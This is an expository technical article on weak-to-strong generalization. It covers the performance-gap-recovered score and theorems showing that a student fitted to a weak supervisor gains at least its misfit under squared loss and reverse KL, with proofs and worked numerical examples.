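# When a strong model provably outperforms its weak supervisor, and how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee

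## Learning from a weaker supervisor: the setting and the measures

A capable model trained on labels from a less capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that produced the labels. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. The less capable model is the supervisor, and the more capable one is the student. Both are usually language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and the student trains on the supervisor's labels during fine-tuning, a short further round of training that adapts a pretrained model to one task. The target is the correct answers, which the student never receives in training.

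Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers at the time steered language models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. If a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of intricate code, no rater can reliably say whether the code is safe to run, and it is unclear how a model trained on such ratings would behave in the cases that the raters got wrong. Nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. In this setup the experimenters know the correct answers, unlike the humans in the real case.

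### The experiment and its score

In a typical task, experimenters split the training data in half. They fine-tune the small model on the true labels of one half, then use it to label the other half. They fine-tune the large model on only those labels. To set a ceiling, they also fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels, which shows how well it could have done with perfect supervision. They then give all three models the same test and score them against the true answers.

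The standard score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling. In one of the paper's side experiments, on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO ResNet-50, a network trained on images without class labels. It reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, so it recovered 4.1 of 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. With a larger DINO network, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The PGR was only about 42%, although this student was more accurate and had improved by more. PGR divides the improvement by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the same improvement gives a lower PGR when the ceiling is higher.

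PGR also becomes unreliable when the ceiling barely beats the supervisor, because the denominator is then close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports PGRs of 1537.5% and −1315.4% in reward-model experiments. These values mostly reflect a tiny denominator. The difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, which the paper also reports, is easier to interpret.

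The main 2023 experiments used pretrained models of the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern across tasks still needs explaining. On 22 language datasets (sentiment, commonsense reasoning, ethics and others, all converted to yes-or-no questions), students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move, PGR was near zero under the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

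Reward modelling came out worst. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and it is the component through which human judgement enters RLHF. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. So the effect was weakest on the task closest to the authors' actual concern, and they concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. (An extra loss term that rewards confident predictions helped a great deal on the language datasets.)

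Later work mostly supports this split between tasks. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left any room for improvement. Preference data remained hard for human-devised methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97. However, when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in the production training of a Claude model, it added half a point, which was within the noise.

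Burns and colleagues give two reasons why these results may not carry over to human supervisors. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could imitate human errors more easily than a large model imitates a small model's errors. Second, the pretraining text already contained human answers to many of the test tasks, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to bring out. The image experiment bears on only the second concern, since the DINO networks had never trained on class labels.

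### A frozen representation and a head

The theorems about this effect compare the student directly with the supervisor in a simplified version of the experiment. They do not use a ceiling model or PGR.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) simplifies the setting by dividing each model into two parts. The representation turns an input into a vector of numbers, and the head, a final layer, turns that vector into an answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the head and leaves the representation as it was after pretraining. The student class is then the set of all functions made up of the student's fixed representation followed by any head that training allows.

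The theory assumes that only the head is trained, whereas Burns and colleagues adjusted all the weights in their main runs. On a subset of the language datasets, heads trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. They also ran the weak-to-strong experiment with heads alone and found qualitatively similar trends. The theory therefore describes a student that is somewhat less accurate than the one people use but probably behaves similarly.

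In this view, the student's advantage lies in its representation. Theories of the effect typically rely on some asymmetry between student and supervisor, though *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether that asymmetry is necessary.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no question appears in two phrasings, A and B, equally often. The correct probability of "yes" is 0.6 for both, because the wording doesn't affect the answer. The supervisor, however, gives 0.9 for phrasing A and 0.5 for phrasing B. The student's representation maps both phrasings to the same vector, so every head returns the same number q for both. The student class consists of these constant predictions, with q anywhere between 0 and 1.

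With squared loss, training looks for the q that minimises the average squared distance to the supervisor's labels:

½(q − 0.9)² + ½(q − 0.5)²

The minimum is at q = 0.7, halfway between the two labels. The student's 0.7 is closer to the truth than the supervisor's 0.9 on phrasing A. On phrasing B, the student's error is the same size as the supervisor's but in the opposite direction.

### Soft labels, cross-entropy and KL

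The labels 0.9 and 0.5 are soft labels, which give a probability for each class. A hard label would keep only the most probable class, so 0.9 and 0.51 would become the same label. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language and reward-modelling tasks, and for chess they used a single best move as the label.

A linear head outputs a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and can be any real number. A probability of 0.5 has logit 0, and 0.9 has logit log 9, about 2.20 (logarithms are natural throughout). The sigmoid function turns a logit back into a probability, and softmax does the same for more than two classes. Reward models also fit this description. Le and colleagues subtract the supervisor's score for one reply from its score for the other and apply a sigmoid to the difference, so the difference is a logit and the result is a soft label.

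Classifiers rarely train on squared loss. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which for two classes, with label p and prediction q, is

XE(p‖q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is the average penalty if one draws a hard label at random with probability p of "yes" and charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the label drawn. A close relative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

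KL(p‖q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the arguments matters. Take phrasing A, where the supervisor's label is 0.9 and the student's answer is 0.7:

KL(0.9‖0.7) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

KL(0.7‖0.9) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

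Both lines compare the same two pairs of probabilities, but with different weights and with the signs of the logarithms reversed. The biggest relative disagreement is over "no", to which the supervisor gives 0.1 and the student 0.3. That disagreement has a weight of 0.1 when the supervisor comes first and 0.3 when the student does.

Write F_w for the supervisor, F_sw for the student after fine-tuning, and F* for the target. Forward KL is KL(F_w‖F_sw), with the supervisor first. Reverse KL is KL(F_sw‖F_w), with the student first. In both cases the loss is the average over inputs. (The word "forward" does not travel well between papers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, define a "forward" projection that puts the student in the first argument, so in the case of KL it minimises reverse KL.)

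Cross-entropy and KL differ by one term. Expand the logarithms in KL(p‖q), and the parts that contain q add up to XE(p‖q), while the parts that contain only p add up to −H(p), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the entropy of p, a measure of how undecided p is. Hence

XE(p‖q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

On phrasing A, the cross-entropy is 0.441, which is the sum of the forward KL, 0.116, and the entropy of the supervisor's label, 0.325. The supervisor fixed its labels before the student's training began, so changing the student cannot change the entropy term. Minimising cross-entropy on soft labels, as fine-tuning usually does, is therefore equivalent to minimising forward KL.

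This is no longer true if we swap the arguments. With the student first, the identity becomes XE(F_sw‖F_w) = KL(F_sw‖F_w) + H(F_sw). The entropy is now the student's, so training can reduce the loss by reducing that entropy. Suppose the student could give any probability for phrasing A. Copying the label 0.9 exactly would reduce reverse KL to zero but leave the swapped cross-entropy at 0.325, while answering 1 would reduce the swapped cross-entropy to 0.105. Minimising the swapped cross-entropy therefore pushes the student towards certainty, and training on reverse KL instead requires subtracting H(F_sw) from the loss.

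Mulgund and Pabbaraju measure each model's error by cross-entropy with the target as the first argument, XE(F*‖F_w) and XE(F*‖F_sw). By the identity, both contain the term H(F*), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the improvement in cross-entropy against the target equals the improvement in KL.

### Convex classes, projection, gain and misfit

A student class is convex if, for any two functions f and g in the class and any weight λ between 0 and 1, the weighted average λf + (1 − λ)g is also in the class. The class of real-valued linear heads is convex because a weighted average of two linear functions is linear. For classifiers, convexity depends on whether we average probabilities or logits. Averaging the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.7, while averaging their logits, 2.20 and 0, gives 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A linear head followed by a sigmoid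 gives a class that is convex in logits but generally not in probabilities. The toy class of single numbers is convex in both.

A target is realisable if the student class contains it, meaning that some head on the student's frozen representation gives the right answer on every input. The target in the toy case is realisable because it is 0.6 for both phrasings, and the student can choose q = 0.6. The supervisor does not have to be in the class, and here it is not, because it gives 0.9 for one phrasing and 0.5 for the other, while the student must give both the same value.

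The projection of the supervisor onto the student class is the member of the class closest to the supervisor under the chosen loss. It represents the result of idealised fine-tuning, with unlimited labelled data and an optimiser that finds the true minimum. Because KL depends on the order of its arguments, there are two KL projections, and they can differ.

That leaves the two quantities that the theorems relate. The gain is the supervisor's loss against the target minus the student's loss against the target. The misfit is the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor once training is over, under the loss or divergence that training minimised. With squared loss in the toy case:

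| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's loss against the target | ½(0.9 − 0.6)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² | 0.05 |
| Student's loss against the target | (0.7 − 0.6)² | 0.01 |
| Gain | 0.05 − 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Misfit | ½(0.7 − 0.9)² + ½(0.7 − 0.5)² | 0.04 |

Gain in this sense means lower loss, which does not necessarily bring higher accuracy. On phrasing A, the supervisor's 0.9 and the student's 0.7 both round to "yes", so they score the same on a test that counts correct answers, even though the student's probability is better.

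### Why not simply copy?

Burns and colleagues observe that with infinite training data, a student that naively fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and score a PGR of zero. This is true if the student class contains the supervisor, because the projection of the supervisor is then the supervisor itself, and misfit and gain are both zero. Burns and colleagues also deliberately created a situation close to this by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is correct", or "incorrect"). Copying became trivial, and the average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

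The toy student cannot copy its supervisor, however much data it gets, because it must assign the same probability to both phrasings. This does not guarantee improvement. Suppose the wording did matter, and the correct probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, as the supervisor had them. The student would train on the same labels, arrive at the same 0.7 and show the same misfit of 0.04, but the supervisor's loss would be zero and the student's 0.04. Nothing in the training run distinguishes the two cases, so fitting the labels as closely as possible does not by itself ensure that what the student fails to copy is the supervisor's errors.

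## Squared loss: why the gain is at least the misfit

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues assumes that the target is realisable, which rules out the case where the supervisor was right and the student is worse. Under squared loss and three further assumptions, the student must then improve on its supervisor by at least the misfit.

### Theorem 1

Write d(f, g) for the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x, each weighted by how often it occurs. The theorem has four assumptions:

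- Training leaves the student's representation fixed and chooses only the head.
- The student class is convex, as the class of real-valued linear heads is.
- The target F* is realisable.
- Training finds the exact minimiser of d(f, F_w) over all f in the student class, as if it had the supervisor's label for every possible input.

Under these assumptions,

d(F_sw, F*) ≤ d(F_w, F*) − d(F_sw, F_w)

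The left side is the student's error. On the right are the supervisor's error and the misfit. Rearranged, the inequality is gain ≥ misfit.

The theorem allows the supervisor F_w to be any function of the input, inside or outside the student class. Since misfit is never negative, as long as the four assumptions hold, the student is never worse than its supervisor, however bad the supervisor is.

### An example with two inputs

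Suppose two inputs are equally likely and the correct value is 0.7 for both. The supervisor gives 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. As with the two phrasings, the student's representation does not separate the inputs, so the student must give both the same value. Minimizing squared loss makes that value the average of the two labels, 0.6.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.3 − 0.7)² | 0.10 |
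| Student's error | (0.6 − 0.7)² | 0.01 |
| Gain | 0.10 − 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Misfit | ½(0.6 − 0.9)² + ½(0.6 − 0.3)² | 0.09 |

If these values are probabilities of "yes", the student also gets more answers right. The supervisor's 0.3 rounds to a wrong "no", while the student's 0.6 rounds to "yes" on both inputs.

The supervisor is off by +0.2 on the first input and −0.4 on the second. These errors split into a shared part, −0.1 on both inputs, and a remainder, +0.3 on the first and −0.3 on the second. The student can represent only the shared part, so it inherits that error, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to its average squared error. The remainder has an average square of 0.09, which is both the misfit and the gain. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the same split into "transmitted" and "filtered" error holds for every student that fits an unconstrained linear head by least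 squares.

A supervisor that answered 0.5 to both inputs would be more accurate than this one, with an error of 0.04 instead of 0.10. But all of its error would be shared. The student would copy the 0.5, so the misfit and the gain would both be zero. The student's error would be 0.04, four times that of the student with the less accurate supervisor.

### The proof

Put the student between the supervisor and the target:

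F_w − F* = (F_w − F_sw) + (F_sw − F*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs gives

d(F_w, F*) = d(F_w, F_sw) + d(F_sw, F*) + 2c

where c is the average of (F* − F_sw)(F_sw − F_w). Subtract the student's error, d(F_sw, F*), from both sides. The left side becomes the gain:

gain = misfit + 2c

So far this is only algebra, and it is true of any student. The assumptions are there to show that c cannot be negative.

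Now move from the student a small fraction t of the way towards the target:

G_t = (1 − t)F_sw + tF*, with t between 0 and 1

The student class contains F_sw, and by realisability it contains F*. By convexity it therefore contains G_t too. Since F_sw is the exact minimiser, G_t cannot fit the supervisor's labels any better, so d(G_t, F_w) ≥ d(F_sw, F_w). Expanding the square once more gives

d(G_t, F_w) = d(F_sw, F_w) + 2tc + t² d(F_sw, F*)

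The last two terms together must therefore be at least zero. Divide them by t, which is positive:

2c + t · d(F_sw, F*) ≥ 0

This holds for every t, however small. As t goes to zero, the second term vanishes and leaves 2c ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

The argument needs small values of t. Setting t = 1, which compares the student directly with the target, yields only 2c ≥ −d(F_sw, F*). This means the target fits the supervisor's labels no better than the student does, which does not establish a gain. Convexity lets us compare the student with functions between it and the target, and for those close to the student, the t² term is negligible beside the term in t.

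*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a bound without assuming convexity or realisability, but the bound still contains a cross term like c. If the class is convex, this term has the right sign and Theorem 1 follows.

### The geometry, and when the two are equal

We can treat each function as a point, with the square root of d as the distance between two points. The student class is then a convex region, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The supervisor usually lies outside this region and the target inside it. The student is the point in the region closest to the supervisor.

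The student, the supervisor and the target form a triangle, and the condition c ≥ 0 means that the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the target would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been the closest point to the supervisor. When an angle of a triangle is at least 90 degrees, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here the opposite side runs from the supervisor to the target, which gives the inequality of Theorem 1. Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), calls this property of projections the Pythagorean theorem.

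The angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit, when the student can also move directly away from the target without leaving its class. Such a move makes t negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so c is at most zero as well as at least zero. Theorem 1 is therefore an equality for unconstrained linear heads, the most common kind, because every point on the straight line through two linear functions is also a linear function.

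The gain exceeds the misfit when the boundary of the class keeps the student from getting closer to the weak labels. Suppose the student in the example could give only values of 0.65 or more, so that it would choose 0.65. The misfit would rise from 0.09 to 0.0925, but the student's error would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025, for a gain of 0.0975. The restriction helps because it excludes the average label of 0.6 but still allows the correct answer of 0.7.

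Other restrictions do harm. Li and Cai describe a student whose training shrinks every output to half the label, a simple stand-in for weight penalties and early stopping, which also pull outputs towards zero. The correct answer is 1, the student class contains it, and the supervisor gives exactly 1. The student gives 0.5. The misfit is 0.25 and the gain is −0.25, even though the class is convex and the target realisable, because training did not return the exact minimiser. (With a supervisor that wrongly says 2, the same student is exactly right.)

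### A target slightly out of reach

Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues relaxes two assumptions together. The target may lie outside the student class, at a squared distance ε from the closest function in it, and the student minimises its average squared error on only n random inputs that the supervisor has labelled. If all the functions have bounded outputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

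d(F_sw, F*) ≤ d(F_w, F*) − d(F_sw, F_w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

Here C measures the complexity of the student class, and O(·) hides constant factors. The theorem shows how quickly the guarantee recovers as the representation improves and the number of labels grows. It does not give the constants, so it cannot be used to establish a gain on any particular dataset.

The proof applies Theorem 1 to the closest function in the class, as a stand-in for the target, and then corrects for the difference. If the student is at distance a from the stand-in, and the stand-in is at distance √ε from the target, the student's squared distance from the target can be as large as

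(a + √ε)² = a² + 2a√ε + ε

For small ε the middle term is much larger than the last, which is why the theorem contains √ε and not ε.

A small change to the example produces this loss. Let the correct values be 0.75 and 0.65. The best single value is still 0.7, so ε is 0.05² = 0.0025. The labels haven't changed, so the student still learns 0.6 and the misfit is still 0.09. But the supervisor's error is now 0.0725 and the student's is 0.0125, so the gain is only 0.06. That is 0.03 less than before, a reduction twelve times as large as ε. If the two correct values were swapped, the gain would be 0.12.

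For unconstrained linear heads fitted exactly, Li and Cai derive a range for the gain, which in the present terms becomes

misfit − 2√(ε · misfit) ≤ gain ≤ misfit + 2√(ε · misfit)

Misfit and ε alone cannot narrow the range of possible gains further. The two altered targets lie at the two ends of their range, 0.09 ± 0.03. In the example with two phrasings, the student whose supervisor was right all along is also at the lower end of its range, with ε and misfit both 0.04 and a gain of −0.04. The gain is certain to be positive when the misfit is more than four times ε. A large misfit is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the student's representation is known to suit the task.

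### A finite number of labels

The terms in n come from a similar calculation. The student trained on n labels may fit the supervisor worse than the ideal student does, but standard sampling theory limits the excess squared error to order n^(−1/2). By the Pythagorean inequality, the squared distance between the two students is at most this excess, so the distance is at most of order n^(−1/4). This distance enters the student's error through the middle term of the expanded square, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many labels.

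A simple student class does better than this. Suppose the two-input student trains on 100 random examples, 45 of which are the first input. It learns 0.57 instead of 0.6. Its error is 0.0169, and the gain of 0.083 is slightly below the misfit of 0.091. Such deviations shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves them.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju treat imperfect optimisation separately from sampling. They still assume convexity and realisability, and show that for any chosen tolerance, a student whose training loss is close enough to the minimum satisfies the inequality to within that tolerance. Their result covers all Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL.

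### Synthetic tasks

Charikar and colleagues first compared gain and misfit on artificial tasks. The true representation was a randomly initialised five-layer network that turned 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each task was a linear function of those features. To imitate pretraining, they fitted a two-layer network for the supervisor and an eight-layer network for the student to ten such tasks, with 2,000 examples per task, and then froze both networks.

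For each of 100 new tasks, they trained a linear head for the supervisor on 2,000 true labels, used it to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and trained the student's linear head on those labels. In one variant, they gave the student the true representation, which made the target realisable. In another, they skipped pretraining and made both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the true one, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student.

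In all three versions the gain was "more or less exactly the misfit", as the authors put it. With the true representation, this was guaranteed up to errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation, because gain and misfit are equal for unconstrained linear heads. The other two versions are better evidence, because the target was outside the student class and Theorem 2 allowed the gain to fall short of the misfit, but it did so only slightly.

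The next experiment swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other. The misfit now matched how much less accurate the student was than its supervisor, and the plots were mirror images of the earlier ones. Because the supervisor's labels were nearly correct, nearly all of the student's departures from them were errors.

The same reversal appeared without swapping the networks' roles when the pretraining data was cut from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer student again did worse than its two-layer supervisor. With so little data, the less expressive two-layer network had learned the better representation, which made it the strong model in the theorem's sense. The paper concludes that "weak" and "strong" should describe the quality of a model's representation, not its expressive power alone.

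In a further test, they passed the output of the linear head through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function. This makes the student class non-convex, so neither theorem applies, but the gain still tracked the misfit.

### Real data and the choice of supervisor

In one set of experiments on real data, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data. The supervisors were eight two-layer transformers, pretrained for only two passes, whose hidden size (the length of their internal vectors) ranged from 8 to 96. The task was to predict physical properties of molecules, such as solubility, on three datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. Other experiments used essays by English learners, scored on six criteria, and French reviews of public services, with BERT-type language models of 110 and 335 million parameters as students. The paper reports that gain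 largely followed misfit on all of these datasets.

Theorem 1 also suggests a way to choose among supervisors. The student's error should be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so one can train a student under each supervisor and keep the student for which this difference is smallest. On the molecular datasets, averaged over three ways of splitting the data, the rule gave these results:

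| Dataset | Hidden size of chosen supervisor | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Chosen student's true error | Lowest true error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 1.071 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.888 | 1.391 | 1.391 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.159 | 4.997 | 3.840 |

The rule found the best student on two datasets and the fourth best of eight on FreeSolv. The numbers agree less well with Theorem 1 than the plots suggest. On Lipop, all eight students' errors exceeded the theorem's upper limit by 0.04 to 0.17. On ESOL the excess was between 1.1 and 3.4, and for four supervisors the limit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms of Theorem 2 are not negligible here. Misfit was therefore some guide to the ranking of the students but was larger than their actual improvement.

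The rule has limited practical use because it requires the supervisor's error against true labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the students' errors directly. It also did no better than always choosing the largest supervisor, which would have picked the same students on Lipop and ESOL, and a student with an error of 4.783 on FreeSolv.

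## Classification: the guarantee for reverse KL

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues covers squared loss, whereas classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy. KL belongs to a family of measures, each of which decomposes in nearly the same way as the square in that theorem's proof. The proof carries over to the whole family, provided that the student is the first argument of the training loss, which for KL means training on reverse KL.

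### Bregman divergences

Take a function φ whose graph curves upwards, and draw the tangent at a point b. The tangent touches the graph at b and lies below it everywhere else. The Bregman divergence D(a, b) is the height of the gap between the graph and the tangent at another point a:

D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b)

Here φ′(b) is the slope of φ at b. The gap is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. For φ(p) = p², the gap is (a − b)², the squared distance.

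To get KL, we use the negative entropy, φ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its slope at p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logit of p. With b = 0.9 and a = 0.7, the function at b is −0.325 and its slope is 2.197, so the tangent at b reaches −0.325 − 0.2 × 2.197 = −0.765 at a. The function at a is −0.611, so the gap is 0.154, which is KL(0.7‖0.9). If we instead draw the tangent at 0.7 and measure the gap at 0.9, we get 0.116, which is KL(0.9‖0.7). The order of the arguments matters because the tangent is drawn at the second one.

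With more than two classes, φ is the sum of p log p over all classes, and the last term of the definition also becomes a sum over classes. For two functions f and g, let D(f, g) be the average of D(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x.

### The three-point identity

Write out the definition for D(F*, F_sw) and for D(F_sw, F_w), and add them. The two φ(F_sw) terms cancel. What remains differs from D(F*, F_w) only in the terms that contain slopes, and collecting those gives

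D(F*, F_w) = D(F*, F_sw) + D(F_sw, F_w) + r

where r is the average of (F* − F_sw)(φ′(F_sw) − φ′(F_w)). Mulgund and Pabbaraju call this the generalised law of cosines. Under squared loss the slope at p is 2p, so r is the term 2c from the earlier proof. Under KL the slopes are logits. Moving the student's error to the left gives

gain = misfit + r

As before, this is only algebra, and it holds for any three functions.

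For KL, the gain and the misfit are both averages of the log-ratio log(F_sw / F_w), where F_sw and F_w are the probabilities that the student and the supervisor give to an answer on a given input. The log-ratio is positive when the student favours the answer more than the supervisor does. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that the gain is its average when the answers come from the target distribution. The misfit is, by the definition of KL, its average when the answers come from the student's own distribution. So r ≥ 0 means that the student's gain over the supervisor is at least as large as it would be if the student's distribution were the target.

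### Why the extra term cannot be negative

Suppose that the student class is convex in probabilities and contains the target, and that training has found the exact minimiser of D(f, F_w) over the class. As in the squared-loss proof, the point G_t = (1 − t)F_sw + tF*, a small step from the student towards the target, is then also in the class and cannot fit the supervisor better than the student does. Now apply the three-point identity with G_t in place of F*. Since G_t − F_sw = t(F* − F_sw), the extra term is exactly t times r:

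D(G_t, F_w) = D(G_t, F_sw) + D(F_sw, F_w) + tr

The left side is at least D(F_sw, F_w), so D(G_t, F_sw) + tr ≥ 0. Dividing by t gives

r ≥ −D(G_t, F_sw) / t

D(G_t, F_sw) is the gap between φ and its tangent after a step proportional to t. Near the point of contact, this gap shrinks faster than the step (under KL, it is roughly proportional to t²), so the right side goes to zero with t. This leaves r ≥ 0, and so gain ≥ misfit.

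The textbook *Parallel Optimization* (2026) proves the same inequality in a way that makes the role of the first argument easier to see. The proof uses the difference D(f, F_w) − D(f, F_sw) as a function of f. The curved part, φ(f), appears in both divergences and cancels, so the difference changes linearly with f. It equals the misfit at the student, f = F_sw, and the gain at the target, f = F*. Along the straight line from the student to the target, it therefore rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. If it fell, a small enough step towards the target would reduce D(f, F_w), and the student would not have been the minimiser. So the difference cannot fall, and the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

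This cancellation requires f to be in the first argument. If f were in the second, moving it would change the slopes, because under KL the slope is the logit, which is not linear in the probability. The effect of a small step would then no longer determine the effect of moving all the way to the target. The straight line must also consist of averages of probabilities, because the first argument of KL is a probability. A class that contains averages of its members' logits but not of their probabilities may contain none of the points on that line between the student and the target.

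### The theorem in two papers

Written out for KL, the result is

KL(F*‖F_sw) ≤ KL(F*‖F_w) − KL(F_sw‖F_w)

Two groups published it in early 2025, and Yao and colleagues describe the two efforts as concurrent and independent. Their Theorem 2 states the inequality for any number of classes, assuming that the student class is convex, that the target is realisable and that training finds the exact minimiser. They prove it much as above, by constructing G_t and separating the terms of order t from those of order t². (In the KL case, one line of the printed proof has F* − F_w where F* − F_sw is needed. The conclusion is unaffected.)

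Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead start from the projection inequality as a known fact about Bregman divergences, and most of their work goes into students that are not exactly optimal. Their Theorem 4.1 says that for every tolerance ε there is a δ such that any student whose training loss is within δ of the minimum satisfies

D(F*, F_sw) ≤ D(F*, F_w) − D(F_sw, F_w) + ε

To prove this, they apply the projection inequality a second time, with the imperfect student in place of the target. This shows that the divergence between the imperfect student and the ideal one is at most the excess training loss. They then assume that a small divergence implies the two functions are close, a property called sequential consistency. KL satisfies it by Pinsker's inequality, which for two classes is KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

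Their Corollary 4.2 restates the theorem in the terms that practitioners use. Adding the target's entropy to both sides turns the two KL losses into cross-entropies:

XE(F*‖F_sw) ≤ XE(F*‖F_w) − KL(F_sw‖F_w)

This again holds to within ε for a nearly optimal student, and exactly for an optimal one.

The underlying inequality is much older than either paper. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) traces the equality case of the KL version to work by Imre Csiszár in 1975. The new step in 2025 was to apply the inequality with a weak supervisor as the point being projected and a trained student as its projection. An experimenter can measure the distance between the two without true labels.

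The convexity assumption is more demanding here than it was for regression, because a sigmoid or softmax after the last linear layer generally makes the class non-convex in probabilities. The theorem as it stands therefore does not apply to an ordinary single head, although Yao and colleagues write that the assumption covers the class of all linear functions and present the theorem as a guarantee for fine-tuning the last linear layer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge the problem and avoid it by training a weighted mixture of many heads.

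### Trained in one direction, judged in the other

Standard fine-tuning amounts to minimising forward KL, but the theorem requires minimising reverse KL. The losses it compares, XE(F*‖F_sw) and XE(F*‖F_w), are still ordinary cross-entropies with the correct label first. Mulgund and Pabbaraju call this recipe of training with reverse KL to achieve a low ordinary cross-entropy "somewhat non-standard, and possibly counterintuitive".

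The mismatch makes more sense given how the proof uses the target. The usual test puts the target in the first argument of the loss. The proof treats the target as one of the functions the student could have become, and compares how well each of them fits the supervisor. This comparison requires the student and the target to be in the same argument, so the student must also come first, with the supervisor second in both cases.

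Reverse KL can be harder to minimize than standard cross-entropy. For a logistic head, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent does not get stuck in a local minimum. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that reverse KL is not convex in the weights. This matters because the theorem requires the student to come close to the minimum.

### The two-input example again

In the example from the previous section, the correct value is 0.7 on two equally likely inputs, the supervisor gives 0.9 and 0.3, and the student must give the same value q to both. Now read these numbers as probabilities of "yes" and train on reverse KL. The derivative of the training loss with respect to q is

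logit(q) − ½(logit 0.9 + logit 0.3)

At the minimum this is zero, so the student's logit is the average of the supervisor's two logits, ½(2.197 − 0.847) = 0.675. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.663, compared with 0.6 under squared loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives the general rule that the best single value for the first argument is found by averaging the slopes φ′ and applying the inverse of φ′ to the result.

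| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's loss | ½ KL(0.7‖0.9) + ½ KL(0.7‖0.3) | 0.246 |
| Student's loss | KL(0.7‖0.663) | 0.003 |
| Gain | 0.246 − 0.003 | 0.243 |
| Misfit | ½ KL(0.663‖0.9) + ½ KL(0.663‖0.3) | 0.243 |

In cross-entropy the supervisor scores 0.857 and the student 0.614. Even a perfect model would score 0.611, the entropy of the target.

Gain and misfit are equal again, and the log-ratios of student to supervisor show why:

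| Answer | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.306 | 0.792 | 0.243 |
| No | 1.216 | −0.730 | 0.243 |

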